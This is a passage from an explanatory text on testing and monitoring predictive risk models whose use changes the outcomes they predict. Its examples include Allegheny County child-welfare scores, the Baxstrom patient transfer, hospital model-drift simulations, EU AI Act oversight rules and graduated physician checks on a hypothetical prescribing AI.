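When the decision-maker's actions would affect the outcome usually used to check a score, checking it against an independent outcome can help. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a score similar to Colorado's that also predicts foster care placement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the county's guidelines strongly encourage call workers to order an investigation when a child has one of the highest scores. Since an investigation can lead the agency to remove a child, a high score could help bring about the placement it predicts.

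Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020), in *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, linked the county's child protection records to those of a Pittsburgh children's hospital. They compared children in the top 5 per cent of scores with those in the bottom half. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* gives the rate of abuse-related injury as 2.0 per 1,000 children in the high-risk group and 0.2 in the low-risk group. The scores were not associated with cancer, which suggests that high scores did not simply reflect more frequent illness.

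The children in the study came to the agency's attention between 2010 and 2016, before call workers started using the score, so acting on the score could not have caused the difference. The hospital records also helped rule out the possibility that the model had learned only which families the agency tended to break up.

Using someone else's records removes errors in how the decision-maker measures the outcome. But if the score is already in use, this method also assumes that acting on the score doesn't affect that outcome. Social workers don't write the hospital's records, but they can affect who gets hurt, and Grimon and Mills found that giving them a score reduced injuries. A visit from a social worker could also lead a family to seek medical care that a child already needed, so Grimon and Mills did not count hospital visits in the first 30 days.

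### The Baxstrom patients

Sometimes an outside event forces an institution to stop acting on its predictions. In 1961 Johnnie Baxstrom finished a prison sentence in New York, but psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital, so the state kept him in one run by the prison service. As long as such patients remained there, nobody could see how they would behave elsewhere. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state had denied Baxstrom equal protection of the law, and New York then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary ones. The psychiatrist Jonas Rappeport called the transfer a "judicially ordered experiment" in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*.

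The sociologist Henry Steadman followed the patients for about four years and reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* that only 26 of the 967 returned to a hospital for the criminally insane at any time. In a sample of 246 patients, 20 per cent had some record of assault. Police arrested 21 of the 121 people in the sample who were released into the community, and courts convicted nine.

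Most of the patients had therefore been less dangerous than psychiatrists had said, but the predictions may still have contained some information. Steadman compared the patients with 359 others whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the previous two years. Only 6 per cent of the approved patients had a record of assault. They were also older, with men averaging 58, compared with 48 in the Baxstrom group, so age could explain much of the difference.

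Such an event is a good test if it affects people regardless of what was predicted for them. The Baxstrom ruling came close, because the state could not hold back the patients it feared most. If hospitals had chosen whom to transfer, they would probably have chosen the safest patients, and the low rate of violence would have been much weaker evidence against the predictions.

The patients had spent an average of 14 years in hospitals for the criminally insane, and about half were still in ordinary mental hospitals when the follow-up ended. Some might have been dangerous when they were younger, or without staff watching them. Steadman warned that they were not typical of new patients, and he did not argue for closing the hospitals. In *Prediction in Psychiatry: An Example of Misplaced Confidence in Experts*, Cocozza and Steadman (1978) later studied psychiatrists' specific predictions of dangerousness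 over three years.

### Monitoring a predictor in use

A one-off test can't show whether a predictor will still be accurate in five years, so hospitals can monitor a model by comparing predicted and actual outcomes for each new patient and adding up the differences. If the total passes a set limit, an alarm prompts someone to investigate. But when doctors treat the patients the model flags, the treatment changes the outcomes, so a mismatch no longer shows whether the model was wrong.

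Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that monitoring only the patients who don't get the extra treatment can work in either of two situations. In the first, treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk, and the same values of any other recorded facts that affect treatment, would have done equally well on average without treatment. In the second, the untreated patients differ from the others, but by an amount that stays constant over time, so a change in their outcomes still reveals a change in the model's accuracy.

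They then simulated different levels of trust in the model. At the highest level, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and almost nobody below it. Greater trust substantially delayed the alarm when the model became inaccurate only for high-risk patients. It had little effect, and may even have brought the alarm forward, when the model became equally inaccurate for low-risk patients, because the errors still showed up in the many low-risk patients who went untreated.

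Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60 per cent risk of a serious infection, but changes in the hospital have reduced the true risk to 30 per cent. If doctors leave 50 of the patients untreated, the hospital will expect 30 infections and see about 15, a clear sign that the model overestimates the risk. If they leave only two untreated, it will expect about one infection and probably see one or none. As doctors come to trust the model more, they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, so a credibility feedback loop can remove the evidence that would have stopped it.

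Doctors' efforts to correct for a bad model can also make its failure harder to detect. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who began to rely more on a risk factor that the hospital didn't record, as they might if they suspected the model was failing. When this change coincided with the failure, the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30 per cent. The doctors' response could protect patients, but it changed which patients went untreated and so made the comparison with earlier patients unreliable.

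Retraining the model also delayed alarms, sometimes because it fixed the problem before the monitoring could detect it. Feng and colleagues recommend using separate data for retraining and monitoring. If problems are likely to affect the patients whom doctors usually treat, they suggest warning doctors not to rely too heavily on the model or, where ethical, withholding its recommendations for some patients at random. Withholding recommendations seems more reliable, since a warning may not change what doctors do.

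### When an experiment is justified

Withholding a prediction is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether using it helps. In the Colorado trial, the software hid some families' scores, so the teams decided those cases as they had before, and the county made scores available for every family afterwards. More children in those families were probably injured than if the teams had seen their scores. But without the trial, the county would not have known that the scores prevented injuries, and might have stopped using them.

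Giving out random predictions is harder to defend. A doctor who believed a random prognosis might end treatment for a patient who would have recovered. If the doctor knew it was random, they would ignore it, and researchers would learn nothing about real prognoses. For decisions like this, researchers have to rely on silent running and on patients who stayed on life support for other reasons.

Where the stakes are lower, an organization can limit the harm by randomizing only cases close to a cut-off, where a small change in the data could have changed the decision. For example, a lender could approve, at random, some of the applicants it would otherwise narrowly reject. It would learn little about the applicants it considers riskiest, but it would also expect to lose the most by lending to them.

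Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle to detect without a costly or unethical experiment, it may be inappropriate to use machine learning at all unless another method can detect the effect. Small effects can matter. If 100,000 people a year receive a prediction that raises their risk of harm by 2 percentage points, about 2,000 more of them will be harmed. But abandoning a model would not remove the problem if people went back to acting on their own untested predictions, as the psychiatrists did in New York.

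### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with contaminated data and excessive trust in separate articles. The rule on feedback loops described earlier is in Article 15 and covers high-risk systems that keep learning while in use. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including most credit scoring and several police tools. The deadline is August 2028 for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws cover. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more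 cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly provided more time.

Article 15 covers contaminated data, but not Captain Deployment's growing trust in a model that never changes. Article 14 is closer because it covers how people use a system's output. But she could know all about automation bias, check the crime records every week, and still conclude that the evidence justified her trust. To avoid that mistake, she would need to know that her patrols had produced the hits, and neither article specifically requires a test that would show this.

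A more direct rule would require developers to report accuracy separately for cases where nobody acted on the prediction. Some systems have no such cases, and their developers would have to say so.

### Checks that loosen as the record grows

A regulator could give an AI system more freedom as its record grows. In a hypothetical example, an AI can prescribe from a short list of skin treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

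The value of such a record depends on both the number of checks and how independent they are. Suppose one in every 100 prescriptions is seriously wrong. If physicians catch every error, they have a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors among 100 patients, but less than a 1 per cent chance among 500. If they tend to accept what the AI proposes and catch only one error in five, those chances rise to 82 per cent and 37 per cent, so 500 of their checks are no more informative than 100 careful ones.

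A physician would provide a more independent check by choosing a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Seeing the AI's choice first could pull the physician's towards it, as an adviser's guess did to participants' judgements in Koehler and Beauregard's experiments.

Patients' recoveries are also weak evidence by themselves, since many might improve with any treatment on the list. To find out whether the AI chooses well, the regulator would have to compare its patients with similar patients whose treatment a doctor chose, and follow up anyone the AI turned away. The weekly sample could become a lasting test if the regulator selected cases at random and physicians decided each one themselves first.
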